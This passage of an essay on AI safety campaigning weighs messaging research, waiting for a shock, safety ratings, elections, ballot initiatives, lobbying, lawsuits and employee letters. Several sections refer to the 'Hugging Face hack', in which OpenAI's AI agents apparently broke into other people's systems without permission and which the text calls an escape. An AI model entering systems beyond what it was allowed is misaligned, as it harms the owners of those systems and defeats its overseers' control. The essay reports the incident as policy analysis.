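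Campaigns may not have to choose between warning about catastrophe and warning about immediate harms. The forum post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. In focus groups run by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, a safety message worked with both conservatives and liberals when it began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face hack, and only then raised catastrophe. An earlier script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which didn't persuade conservatives, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, and it measured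 only reactions in small groups. Still, participants backed the six policies in the script even when they didn't fear catastrophe, so a campaign may not need to convince people of that danger before seeking their support.

### Waiting for a shock

Voters who don't act on AI now might do so after something terrible happens. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned it. On this view, the low priority voters give AI today is a poor guide to how they would vote once they felt the harm themselves.

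The abortion example shows that opinion can turn into votes quickly, but abortion differed from AI in several ways. The Supreme Court took away a right that people already had, and the gift card experiments on privacy suggest that people will do more to keep something than to gain it. Voters also knew which party to blame and what they wanted back, whereas many adults trust neither party on AI.

The Hugging Face hack was a small test of the theory. Perrigo describes it as the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had long expected. Yet most people in Engagious' August focus groups hadn't heard of it, though many were horrified when they did, and in November hardly any voters said AI had driven their choice. (So awareness can be a bottleneck after all, at least for particular events.)

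Officials paid more attention. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports that lawmakers demanded information from OpenAI. But within days of the news, many large companies had signed a letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and dozens of firms led by the chipmaker Nvidia had formed an alliance to promote open-source AI for cybersecurity. A shock helps groups that already have a demand ready, and in July those groups were the companies. The Cambridge Analytica scandal helped produce a privacy law in California partly because a ballot initiative was already under way.

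Shocks can also fade before they change anything. The forum post considers the objection that even a warning as damaging as COVID-19 led to little lasting reform, because political will disappeared as life returned to normal. It answers that AI won't go away as a pandemic does, so people's exposure will keep growing. That seems right for jobs and chatbots, but less convincing for a single hack that most people never hear about.

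A worse problem is that the shock might be the catastrophe itself. Resistbot's open letter to Congress, *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It's Too Late*, warns that by then "there may be no meaningful opportunity to correct our mistakes." Waiting for mass unemployment before acting is a bad plan, but society could survive it because the unemployed can still vote. Waiting can prevent extinction only if smaller accidents come first and voters recognize them as warnings. Campaigns can't count on that, but they can have a bill and a coalition ready in case it happens.

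### Boycotts and safety ratings

To work, QuitGPT needs customers to leave, or at least enough bad publicity to worry the company. The evidence so far points more to bad publicity than to lost customers. People boycotting over safety would also need a way to tell careful developers from careless ones. The Future of Life Institute tries to provide one with its AI Safety Index, which rates AI companies. The institute says the latest edition came out in summer 2026.

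Ratings work only if buyers see them when they choose and have a better-rated product to switch to. The Pittsburgh shoppers who paid extra for privacy saw the ratings beside the prices. Someone downloading a chatbot from an app store sees no safety rating, so the index probably matters more to journalists, employees and large customers. A university, for example, could refuse contracts with any developer below a certain grade.

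Safety ratings could make AI developers compete on safety. But they can't slow the whole industry, because customers who leave one company mostly go to another. The ratings are also of little use if every developer scores badly.

### Elections and ballot initiatives

Electoral campaigns depend on voters giving AI priority over other issues, or on politicians fearing that they will. Public First supports candidates who favor stronger safety rules. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the institute's Protect What's Human campaign, which promotes regulation to the public, starts in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina and could spend up to $8 million. That is less than a tenth of what Leading the Future, the network that wants lighter rules, announced at its launch.

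In 2026, very few people seem to have voted based on AI, so these campaigns are unlikely to create a large bloc of AI safety voters soon. They have a better chance of protecting legislators from the industry's attacks. A state senator who already favors an audit law may only need to know that someone will pay for ads supporting her if Leading the Future attacks her.

Ballot initiatives don't require voters to rank AI above other issues. Residents' groups have used local measures against data centers, and Alastair Mactaggart used the threat of a statewide one to get California's privacy law. An initiative needs money to gather signatures and wording that voters still support after opponents describe the cost. Initiatives are probably the most direct way to turn worry about AI into law where they are available, but only about half the states allow them, and the federal government doesn't.

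The difficulty of amending an initiative gave Mactaggart leverage, but it also worsens Leicht's problem of outdated demands. An AI initiative that fixed a technical threshold could be obsolete within two years and still be in force. A measure that required independent testing and let an agency set the details would stay relevant longer, but the industry could then lobby the agency.

### Officials, courts and staff

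ControlAI's strongest results come from meetings with lawmakers. By March 2026, it had briefed 279 of them, and more than 110 British lawmakers had recognized superintelligence as a national security threat (ControlAI, 2026). *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares this outreach with eight other British campaigns and concludes that giving it more funding would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk from AI.

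This strategy needs legislators to follow through, and signing a statement only shows that they say they are concerned. A backbencher risks very little by signing, but voting against her party can end her career. ControlAI has led debates in the House of Lords and an amendment in the Commons, but the government's AI bill has stalled, according to the forum post. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders took up the demand for a permanent ban on superintelligence in September, but his bill isn't law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to take up that demand.

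Lawsuits need even less public support. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court to bar OpenAI and its AI agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and isn't asking for money. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If LASST won, another escape could put OpenAI in violation of a court order, which would be a good reason to contain its models more carefully. But LASST doesn't seem to have been a victim of the hack, so the court may question its right to sue. Like Max Schrems in Europe, LASST can enforce only protections that already exist.

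At the Senate hearing the next day, which Altman declined to attend, Republican Senator Josh Hawley asked why AI developers shouldn't pay for the damage their systems cause. A law requiring this would give many more people grounds to sue.

AI company employees have unusual leverage because they build the models. In July, more than 1,300 of them signed an open letter warning that AI is developing faster than people's ability to understand or control it, according to 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*. The letter had fewer signers than the Pennsylvania petition. The signers asked governments to make a slowdown possible but didn't threaten to strike. How many of them would risk their jobs or shares is as uncertain as how many worried customers would cancel.

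### Making it easier to act

Whatever its strategy, a group can get more worried people to act by asking for something specific. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* seeks a million signatures for a future in which AI "serves humanity", a goal that a legislator can endorse without doing anything. 5 Calls, a website that helps people phone Congress, provides a script for asking a representative to cosponsor H.R. 9917, which would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models. Congress publishes the names of cosponsors, so callers can check whether their representative has signed on. Specific requests also suit skeptics of government. Conservatives in Engagious' groups were more receptive to particular safeguards than to "more regulation".

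Campaigns can also make it quick to act. During the fight over blocking state AI laws, a forum post titled *Urgent* listed tasks by length, such as five minutes to contact Senate leaders, and included sample scripts. Team Human uses each signer's postal code to send the signature to that person's own representative, which turns a global petition into messages from constituents. However, legislators know how little effort a click takes, so a one-minute act is most useful for finding people who will later make a phone call or come to a hearing.

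Climate campaigns offer some evidence on wording. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people and found that emphasizing social relevance increased their sharing of news articles the most. *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (The Stanford Daily, 2026) reports that positive messages drove collective action in another test of 17 approaches, on 31,324 Americans. AI may be different, but in the petition experiment, too, people who chose the balanced petition signed more often than those who chose the protective one.

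Protective defaults require the least action from the public, and Apple's tracking prompt showed how much difference changing a default can make. An AI company could turn off companion features on children's accounts until a parent turns them on. A law could keep a new model off the market until an independent tester clears it. Developers would then have to get clearance before releasing a model, instead of the public having to act to stop them. Setting a default still takes pressure at the start, but afterward it protects even people who have stopped paying attention.

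Campaigns could learn much more about what works by counting the actions people actually take. Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* to test messages on about 1,600 people in the United States and Britain. That is less than 1% of what Protect What's Human might spend.
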